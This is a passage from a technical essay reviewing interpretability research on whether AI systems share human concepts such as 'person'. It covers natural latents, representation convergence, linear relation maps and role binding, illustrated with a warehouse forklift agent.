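A human body is a plausible example. Its parts move together, and knowing that something is a person helps to predict its shape, movements and response to a horn. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* similarly argues that greater intelligence need not make a system's concepts of everyday kinds, such as people, dogs and tables, stranger. Once a system can reliably pick out people, there may be no better features for predicting who belongs to the category than the ones humans use. The ancient Greeks' concept of a dog has not needed replacing, even though physicists have replaced Greek concepts of matter.

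The essay doesn't make this claim about systems that haven't yet learned the category, and it predicts that theoretical concepts will become alien. There may also be many equally accurate ways to divide up the world, and human needs may determine which one people use. In that case, an AI with different needs could draw the boundary of "person" differently. It might even stop believing that human beings exist, which would be an extreme case of the ontological crisis described earlier.

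### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that makes part of the hypothesis precise. Take two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

The first condition, mediation, requires the observations to be independent once we know $\Lambda$. The second, redundancy, requires that we can recover $\Lambda$ from any single observation. $H$ is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separated portions of a gas at equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either portion, and once we know it, learning the exact positions of the molecules in one portion doesn't help us predict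 those in the other.

For a smaller example, suppose two cameras cover an aisle. Let $\Lambda$ be 1 if a worker is standing there and 0 if not. $\Lambda$ is natural because either picture alone reveals it and, given $\Lambda$, the pictures vary only by random flicker that is independent between the cameras.

Suppose the operator's model uses $\Lambda$, while the agent's model uses an unfamiliar variable $\Lambda'$. Both models make the same predictions about the pictures, and the pictures are also independent given $\Lambda'$. The theorem guarantees that $\Lambda$ is a function of $\Lambda'$. If $\Lambda'$ left any doubt about whether the worker was there, the pictures would not be independent given $\Lambda'$, because both pictures would still show whether she was there. For example, $\Lambda'$ might combine the worker's presence with the flicker of camera 1, in which case its value would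 still determine whether she was there.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no such guarantee is possible if the operator's latent satisfies mediation but not redundancy. The agent could then use the picture from camera 1, $X_1$, as its latent. The two pictures are independent given $X_1$, because conditioning on $X_1$ fixes its value.

The result tolerates small errors. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and each observation leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty, the agent's latent determines the operator's to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits. With larger errors, this bound can guarantee almost nothing. Suppose the worker is in the aisle half the time and each camera is independently wrong 10% of the time. One picture then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her presence. The theorem limits the uncertainty to 0.94 bits,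 which is barely less than the 1 bit there was before any observation.

More data improves the guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of the same biased coin. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the other, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines this to within about 0.12 bits.

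Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each observation settles some fact with certainty and the observations are independent once we know that fact. If the pallets hide the worker from both cameras, her presence is not a natural latent of the two pictures, though it might be one for other observations, such as footage of her entering and footage of her leaving. Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures that a translation exists but doesn't provide it, or show that the agent's planner uses the variable. It also can't settle boundary cases such as whether an embryo is a person, because two people can agree on every prediction about the embryo and still disagree about that.

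### Whether trained networks converge

Researchers can test whether different systems form the same concepts by comparing real networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal forms.

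Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence of convergence, but some of the similarity came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of error. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of activations give higher similarity scores to networks with more activations per layer, even when the activations are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models higher scores.

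They corrected for both by shuffling the data. With images and captions in their original pairs, they computed the similarity $s$ between a vision model and a language model. They then shuffled the captions many times and found the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

so a raw similarity of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with captions. Before the correction, a standard global measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the global measures no longer rose systematically with scale.

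One kind of agreement survived the correction. For each item, Gröger and colleagues listed its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. Chance overlap is about 1%, and the correlation between overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

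If this pattern applies to people, two models will both place a photograph of a welder near photographs of other workers. They may still differ in how far they place a mannequin from a person, and a threshold for "human" depends on that distance. These scores also average over all kinds of content, so two models can have high overall agreement and still differ on one concept.

Researchers disagree about how much convergence remains and what causes it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. That comparison used the kind of global measure that Gröger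 and colleagues found unreliable, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but it does show that models can score high without having learned about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that two models can share a statistical pattern without either representing reality correctly.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) offers a clue about the cause. Concepts that often occur together formed clear clusters in three of four models, but disguised synonyms did so in only one. This suggests the models learned which words appear near each other more reliably than which words mean the same thing. A warehouse agent with that weakness might group "worker" with "hard hat" and fail to recognize an unusual description of a worker.

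A stronger test is to move a concept from one network to another. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) learned a mapping between networks with different starting weights and architectures, and used it to transfer the value of a variable, such as the number of items counted so far. Researchers could try the same with a variable for whether someone is in an aisle. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question of whether representations converge as largely unexplored for world models that predict the effects of actions, which are the kind a planner needs.

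### Agreement between models and people

The operator needs the agent's concept to match people's, so agreement among models is not enough. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains are both approaching the same representation of reality, the representations in larger and more capable models should be closer to those in brains.

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found that language models' concepts match people's, but less so for concepts relevant to "human" and "harm". Twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, including space, emotion and animacy. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's on eight of the dimensions, but the improvement was not statistically significant for emotion and animacy.

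Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, then tested how well the models' ratings and people's ratings each predicted the activity that the storyteller and listeners shared. Overall, the two sets of ratings predicted it about equally well. Among the individual dimensions, animacy showed the largest difference between the patterns based on the models' ratings and those based on people's. On a separate measure of overlap, however, larger models came closer to the human pattern for animacy, but not for emotion. The study relied on ratings that models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 gave when prompted, which may differ from what their activations encode.

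### When people's concepts differ

Another difficulty is that people don't share a single set of concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti and colleagues (2023) asked people how similar various animals and politicians were, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct meanings across the population. Participants also overestimated how many others shared their meanings.

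Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems have to share people's concepts before they can share their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how an AI system can otherwise misread people's values. Someone who stands in a bike lane because she hasn't noticed it may seem to want a bicycle to hit her. A warehouse driver who mistakes a slumped worker for a pile of jackets may seem not to mind running people over.

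The experiment used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone values from what she does. A simulated person, Alice, walks through three grids towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some of the blocks in her way have light blue notches that she can walk through. If she doesn't understand this, she treats every block as solid. In one grid she can reach the pink goal without using a notch, and she goes there. In the other two, she can reach the pink goal only through a notch, and she goes to the yellow one.

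The standard method assumes that Alice understands the grid. Rane and colleagues compared it with a method that infers her reward function $R$ and her understanding of the grid $\tilde{T}$ together from her path $\zeta$:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

For example, suppose Alice makes the choice her goal and understanding predict 90% of the time (an invented figure). If she understands notches and prefers pink, the probability of her three choices is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.009$. If she understands notches and prefers yellow, it is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$, so the standard method favours yellow by nine to one. The joint method also includes the possibility that she prefers pink but doesn't understand notches, which gives $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If all four combinations of preference and understanding are equally likely beforehand,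 the joint method gives an 82% probability that she prefers pink.

Rane and colleagues' simulations gave the same result. When Alice preferred pink but didn't understand notches, the standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The two methods performed equally well when she understood notches. One hundred people also watched the same paths. 70% inferred her preference correctly in the case where she preferred pink but didn't understand notches, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. Across the four cases, people's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, though four cases are too few to measure a correlation well.

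Rane and colleagues specified in advance which feature Alice might overlook, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless such features. The method also needs behaviour that helps distinguish what Alice wants from what she overlooks. Without the grid in which she reached the pink goal, even the joint method would give a 66% probability, on the invented numbers, that she preferred yellow. The same ambiguity affects the concept of a human. Someone who supports research on embryos may not regard an embryo as a person, or may regard it as one but give its interests less weight, and her choices alone may not show which.

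## Relations encoded as maps between concept vectors

An agent that represents tools and injuries also has to represent which tools can cause which injuries, such as that a box knife can cut someone and a heat gun can burn someone. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. If a network has a vector for every subject and object, a relation can be a function that turns the subject's vector into the object's. The relation "can injure" would turn the vector for a tool into the vector for the injury it causes.

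### Offsets and matrices

The simplest such function adds the same vector, called an offset, to every subject. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) traces this account to 2013 work by Mikolov and colleagues on vectors that a network had learned for single words. For relations such as that between a country and its capital, the difference between the two words' vectors was roughly the same from pair to pair. To complete the analogy "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?", a program subtracts "France" from "Paris", adds "Japan" and looks for the nearest word.

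Suppose a network has the vectors $(1, 0)$ for "knife", $(0, 1)$ for "heat gun", $(2, 1)$ for "cut" and $(1, 2)$ for "burn". The offset from "knife" to "cut" is $(1, 1)$. Adding it to "heat gun" gives $(1, 2)$, the vector for "burn", so this offset represents "can injure".

Now suppose that "cut" is at $(0, 2)$ and "burn" at $(2, 0)$. The offset from "knife" to "cut" becomes $(-1, 2)$, which takes "heat gun" to $(-1, 3)$. The nearest injury to that point is "cut", which is wrong, and no other offset gets both tools right. A matrix does:

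$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A heated knife with the vector $(1, 1)$ would map to $(2, 2)$, the sum of "cut" and "burn". A matrix can also remove irrelevant differences, such as the colour of a tool's handle, by multiplying them by zero, whereas an offset preserves every difference between two tools.

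Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, proposed representing concepts as vectors and relations as matrices. Their system learned both from a list of known facts, then multiplied a concept's vector by a relation's matrix to infer facts missing from the list. In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), they reported that the system generalised better than any previously published method on a task about family relationships. Another version, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, handled relations that can have several correct answers, such as "can injure".

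### Estimating a relation's map from a language model

Paccanaro and Hinton built their system to represent relations as matrices. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether language models, which learn only to predict text, end up with something similar. They looked for a matrix and an offset together, which mathematicians call an affine map:

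$$o \approx W s + b.$$

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", $s$ is the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues estimated the map in four steps.

1. They took eight subjects for which the model knew the answer, and wrote a prompt for each that expressed the relation. The other seven facts came first, as examples.
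2. For each prompt, they computed the Jacobian matrix, which here gives the rates at which $o$ changes with $s$. They also computed the offset $b = o - Ws$ that makes the map exact for that subject.
3. They averaged the eight matrices to get $W$ and the eight offsets to get $b$.
4. They multiplied $W$ by a constant, 2.25 for the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, because the averaged Jacobian underestimated how much $o$ changes.

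The J-lens described earlier also averages Jacobians, but over ordinary text, so its matrix isn't specific to any relation.

The first test was whether the map predicted the same first token as the model for new subjects, a measure they call faithfulness. The second was whether inverting the map could change the model's answer. To change the answer from $o$ to $o'$, they added

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

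to the subject's activation. In the two-dimensional example, changing "cut" to "burn" requires $\Delta s = (-1, 1)$, which turns the knife's vector into the heat gun's. A real $W$ barely responds to many directions, and a full inverse would magnify the noise in them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used a pseudoinverse $W^{\dagger}$ that keeps only the strongest directions.

The tests covered 47 relations and over 10,000 facts: 26 relations were factual, 8 commonsense, 6 linguistic and 7 about biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. For 48% of the relations, the map recovered the model's answer for most subjects. On GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 0.59 over all relations, and edits succeeded in 81% of cases when the layer and the number of directions were tuned for each relation. An offset alone was less faithful, and so was a matrix fitted to the same eight examples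 by ordinary regression.

Linear maps failed almost completely for some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers in more than 6% of cases. Failures were most common where the answers were names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly. Linear maps were also a poor fit for the relation between a task and the tool for it. They may fit "can injure" poorly too, since that relation also depends on what a tool does.

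A map can sometimes recover a fact that the model's output contradicts. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and let it complete a third statement. GPT-J gave the true answer for 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The relation's map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first for 54% of the prompts and in the top three for 71%. A safety monitor could use such a map to check whether an agent that calls a solvent harmless has stored the fact that the solvent is poisonous.

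### From relations to concept directions

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) used the inverse to find concept directions. Each concept combines a relation with an object, such as "located in France". For each concept, they averaged $W^{\dagger}(o - b)$ over the training prompts with that object and scaled the result to length 1. In the two-dimensional example, inverting the map for "burn" gives $(0, 1)$, the direction for "can burn someone". A new tool with the vector $(0.2, 0.9)$ scores 0.9 on it.

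They also estimated the map using all the tokens of the object instead of only the first, and took the object's activation from a layer before the last. The classification test was to choose the right object for an unseen subject, such as the country for a city. In the editing test, they subtracted one concept's direction and added another's, and counted the edit as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

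| Method | Llama 2 7B: classification | Llama 2 7B: editing | GPT-J: classification | GPT-J: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Linear probe (a support vector machine) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average activation for the object | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The inverted map did best on both tests, possibly because its direction comes from the model's own computation, while a probe can rely on anything that correlates with the label. The editing scores cannot be compared with those of Hernandez and colleagues, who required the new answer to become the model's top prediction. Chanin and colleagues left out one-to-one relations, such as a country's capital, because in these an unseen subject never has a familiar answer.

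### What the maps have in common

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* that relation maps mostly extract broad properties of the subject, such as an associated gender or country, rather than specific relations. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. In GPT-J, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were nearly interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map did better on character traits than the map estimated from character traits.

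If "can injure" works this way, its map might extract whichever injury a network associates with an object. It would then return "cut" for both a knife and cut-resistant gloves. A designer could check for this by applying the map to protective equipment, bandages and other things that people mention alongside injuries but that don't cause them.

Shared structure also makes the maps compressible. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a model that builds all of them from shared components, and it stayed accurate with fewer than one million. But on a larger set of 79 relations, the model's average accuracy for unseen subjects was only 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer. It could produce a working map for an unseen relation only if the training set included a very similar one. Arithmetic was an exception. After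 training on relations such as "plus 6", the model reached an accuracy of 0.96 on unseen ones.

The offset and matrix accounts each fit some relations better than others. Xia and Kalita tested the matrix alone, then with the offset, on word pairs from a standard analogy dataset. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the map gave the same answer as the model.

| Relations | Model | Matrix alone | Matrix and offset |
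|---|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural | GPT-J | 90 | 95 |
| Other relations, such as encyclopedic facts | GPT-J | 40 | 61 |
| Plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | Llama 7B | 56 | 68 |
| Things and their colours | Llama 7B | 19 | 70 |

An offset without the matrix scored 45% on colours. There are few common colours, so an offset that makes them more likely may get many answers right. For the same reason, a test of "can injure" needs enough different injuries that always answering "cut" scores badly.

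### Where the facts come from

A theory of how networks memorise facts may explain why such maps exist. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a subject's vector is a sum of components, one for its answer to each relation. The vector for methanol might contain components for the harm it does, its colour and its boiling point. Given a relation, the network's MLP selects the matching component. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer network can store the answers to $R$ relations for $N$ subjects in this way using vectors with dimension proportional to $R \log N$, which grows very slowly as subjects are added.

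They then trained small networks on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, networks that could adjust their subject vectors memorised all the facts with vectors of length 128, while networks with fixed random vectors needed 512. They also replaced all the facts by rewriting only the subject vectors. The unchanged MLP retrieved many of the new facts, so it had learned to select components rather than store the facts itself. When the vectors were somewhat too short, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. A hazard lookup that failed in a similar way would return methanol's colour when the planner queried its toxicity.

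In larger models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vector the model uses to score the answer as its next word. They say that Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding of these output vectors. The new maps were trained on far more examples per relation and with a different objective. On facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that three models knew, they ranked the answer's first token highest in the whole vocabulary in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. A method that uses eight examples can therefore miss existing structure. However, Ravfogel and colleagues tested the selection mechanism causally only in their small networks, so the larger models may not use the information that these maps extract.

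A chain of relations is harder to follow than a single relation. An agent that wants to know which organ the main ingredient of a cleaning product damages has to identify the ingredient and then look up the organ. If the subject vector stored the answer to every chain of $k$ relations, its length would have to grow roughly as $R^k$, where $R$ is the number of relations. Ten relations, for example, allow 1,000 chains of three. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network can avoid this growth by writing out each intermediate answer. In their experiments, small networks that did so followed chains of four relations almost perfectly, while networks that answered directly did much worse as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew.

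*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that a model is more likely to represent a relation linearly the more often the relation's subjects and objects occur together in the training text. A linear map may therefore work for common hazards such as knives but fail for an obscure industrial chemical.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, reach the related conclusion that much of a map's success depends on what the subject's activation already contains. They built a general readout of that content without specifying the relation. Across 28 relations in the model Olmo-3-7B, how highly the readout ranked the model's answers correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. They also found that the usual test can be too easy because it checks only the first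 token, which for a person's university is often just "University".

### Testing a formal definition

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested a stricter definition, proposed by Marconato and colleagues in 2025. Take a sentence $s$, a question $q$ about it and a short list of possible answers. The model encodes the question linearly if there are weights $w_y$ and offsets $b_y$ such that

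$$p(y \mid s, q) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot f(s) + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot f(s) + b_{y'})}$$

for every answer $y$ and every sentence. The left side is the probability that the model gives to $y$ when someone asks the question. The right side uses only $f(s)$, the activation for the sentence without the question. A linear readout therefore has to reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its preferred answer.

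Valer and colleagues tested four questions, about a sentence's language, tense, truth and subjectivity. They trained the readouts on 80% of each question's dataset of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences and tested them on the rest. For tense and truth, the readout's answers matched the model's with an F1 of about 0.9 or higher in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For language, the score was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. The Jacobian method came close to these readouts only on truth. The comparison is not entirely fair, because that method needed different prompts, which in two cases biased the model towards particular answers regardless of the sentence.

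Even a readout that meets this definition can be wrong about the world. Llama distinguished opinions from facts no better than always guessing the more common label would, but the readout still matched Llama's answers with an F1 of 0.88. If a model wrongly represented a solvent as safe, an accurate readout would give a planner the same error.

### What a planner can look up

A planner could use such maps to look up general facts about the things in its plans. Before a forklift agent moved a load, it could apply a map for "poisons people" to the activation for each substance on board. The designer could use the method of Chanin and colleagues to turn the map into a direction, so that each check would take a single dot product. The planner could then penalize any plan likely to spill a poisonous substance near workers, without querying the model separately about every item. Before relying on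 the map, the designer would have to test it on rare substances and on harmless things that people often mention alongside poisons.

The planner can't use the same lookup to find out who is being poisoned. Methanol is poisonous whether the drum is sealed or leaking, and whether or not anyone is nearby, so a correct map returns the same answer in every case. The planner needs other parts of its world model to predict a leak and to locate the workers.

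A separate map from poisoners to victims would not solve this, because a fixed map always gives the same output for the same input. That works for a lasting fact about methanol, but not for events in which people change roles. A driver might splash a colleague with methanol today and be splashed by her tomorrow. The model therefore has to represent who fills which role in each event. Researchers call this role binding.

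## How models encode who does what to whom

"The robot harms the human" and "the human harms the robot" contain the same three concepts. A planner that has to protect people should avoid the first outcome, but the second may mean only that the robot needs repairs.

A plain sum of concept vectors ignores order, so "the robot harms the human" and "the human harms the robot" have the same sum. For example, if the vector for "robot" is $(1, 0)$, "human" is $(0, 1)$ and "harms" is $(1, 1)$, both sentences add up to $(2, 2)$. No readout can recover the victim from that sum, and adding dimensions doesn't help.

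A network could instead have separate concepts for "robot as the one that harms" and "robot as the one that suffers harm". With 10,000 nouns and ten roles, it would need 100,000 vectors. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) consider this unlikely for language models because the models would have to learn so many concepts. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the underlying difficulty of representing which thing fills which role.

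### Tensor product representations

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that needs only one vector for each noun and one for each role. He called the nouns and other elements of a statement fillers. In our pair of sentences, the roles are agent (whoever acts) and patient (whoever undergoes the action). To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, we multiply every number in $f$ by every number in $r$, which gives a matrix called the tensor product. A statement is the sum of these matrices:

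$$M = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}.$$

To find out which filler has role $j$, we multiply $M$ by an unbinding vector $u_j$. This vector has a dot product of 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other role, so only one filler remains:

$$M u_j = \sum_i f_i \,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j.$$

Let the agent role be $(1, 0)$ and the patient role $(0, 1)$. We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. "The robot harms the human" and "the human harms the robot" then become

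$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here the unbinding vectors equal the role vectors. Multiplying $M_1$ by the patient vector $(0, 1)$ gives $(0, 1)$, the vector for "human", so the patient is the human. Multiplying $M_2$ by the same patient vector gives $(1, 0)$, the vector for "robot". A designer could give a planner a readout by taking the dot product of the result with the vector for "human", which is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second.

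The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If the patient role were $(1, 1)$, the unbinding vector for the agent would be $(1, -1)$, and it would still return the right filler. But if both roles had the same vector, the two sentences would again have the same representation.

### Fitting tensor products to real networks

A network's activation is a list of numbers with no labelled rows or columns. Researchers therefore test whether it is close to a matrix like $M$ that someone has written out as a list and passed through a linear map:

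$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}(M) + b.$$

Zhang and McCoy fitted this equation to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They learned the filler vectors, the role vectors and the linear map together. The equation accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the activations of three embedding models, which are trained to summarise a text in one vector. For three language models, it accounted for more than 60% of the variance at the final full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is weaker for the language models because they are not trained to summarise a sentence at that token.

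A plain sum of word vectors would also account for some of this variance, because it records which words are present. Zhang and McCoy used unbinding to derive readouts for the subject and the object from the fitted equation. These readouts did about as well as probes trained for the same task, which is better evidence that the model encodes roles than the variance explained.

McCoy and colleagues showed that such structure affects behaviour. They edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" was bound to the object instead of the subject. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Their equation also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even though they had fitted it only to sentences with "scientist" in other roles. A warehouse agent would need the same flexibility to predict that a new machine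 would injure a worker if it had read about the machine only as something that workers repair.

The sentences in Zhang and McCoy's test were all in the active voice, so the agent always came first, and a network could fit them by recording word order alone. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, separated role from word order. They compared "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive sentence that means the same, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and with an active sentence that reverses the roles, "the author saved the lawyer". In all four models they tested, the representation of the original was closer to that of the reversed sentence than to that of the passive one. The 117 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive sentence to be more similar.

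This matters for the planners described earlier that score a plan by the distance between two activations. If such a planner used activations like these, "the forklift hit the worker" would be closer to "the worker hit the forklift" than to "the worker was hit by the forklift".

A small group of units could still encode the roles without much effect on overall similarity. To look for such a group, Denning and colleagues used 12 sentence structures, such as "it was the milk that the man gave the woman". They trained linear classifiers to judge whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. In the best layer, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures they held out for testing.

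Attention heads did better in BERT, where one head's weights identified matching roles with 79% accuracy, and in most structures the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient. Denning and colleagues couldn't run this test on the other three models because it requires words to attend to later words as well as earlier ones. They acknowledge that the activations may also carry role information at other tokens or in a nonlinear form. Their largest model had eight billion parameters, and none had training beyond predicting words.

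### Binding identifiers

Roles alone aren't enough to represent a text that describes several events. Suppose a warehouse log reads, "Ana drives the red forklift. Ben drives the blue one." Ana and Ben are both bound to the driver role and both forklifts to the vehicle role, so a sum of these four bindings doesn't record who drives which forklift.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models solve this with a kind of tag, which they call a binding identifier. Their main test used short texts in which, for example, Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. According to their account, the activation at the $k$-th name $e$ and the activation at the $k$-th country $a$ are

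$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The first term identifies the word, and the second is the tag for pair $k$. To output the city Bob lives in, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his.

Addition works here because each word has its own activation, although it failed for the robot and the human. The network stores "Ana plus tag 0" and "Ben plus tag 1" at separate tokens. If it added them into a single vector, the result would be the same as for "Ana plus tag 1" and "Ben plus tag 0".

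Feng and Steinhardt tested the account by swapping tags. They estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the activation of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model began to place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, as it should if the account is correct. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

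Tags measured in one task often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from texts with three countries and inserted tags they had measured in texts about coloured shapes or fruit. The model then answered 71% of questions correctly with the shape tags and 80% with the fruit tags, compared with 88% for tags from the country task itself and 33% for guessing. With tags from longer biographies, accuracy was only 47%. In one question-answering task, however, the model bound words by a different mechanism.

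### Retrieving one item from a long list

These experiments used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. In one example, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and must say what Tim loves. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with one from a second prompt, which listed "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asked what Ann loves. The model's answer to the first prompt then depends on what the replacement activation contains.

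| Mechanism | What the activation contains | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair in the list" | Jam |
| Lexical | "The pair that includes Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a small Gemma model with 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism dominated at both ends of the list but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups. The model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group, and on the reflexive one when it was the first. Information moves only from earlier words to later ones, so in "Tim loves tea", the activation for "Tim" can't contain "tea". Answering "Who loves tea?" therefore requires a pointer to "Tim".

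A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted the small model's answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The older view, that the model always picks the item at exactly the right position, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all the answers as equally likely. A positional mechanism that could also pick neighbouring items scored between 0.69 and 0.84 on its own.

If an agent used the same mechanisms to look up a forklift's driver in the middle of a long log, its most likely mistake would be to name the driver in an adjacent entry. Filler sentences between the entries also weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise for early entries. A test on sentences about two people could therefore make a monitor look more reliable than it would be on a full incident report.

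### Assembling readouts into statements

A monitor can use binding information to reconstruct whole statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed a method for this called propositional probes. For the warehouse log, one readout would find the names and another would find the vehicles. The method would then compare these tokens in the subspace that carries binding information and join those that match. Its output would be Drives(Ana, red forklift) and Drives(Ben, blue forklift), whereas a list of active concepts would contain only "Ana", "Ben", "red", "blue" and "drives".

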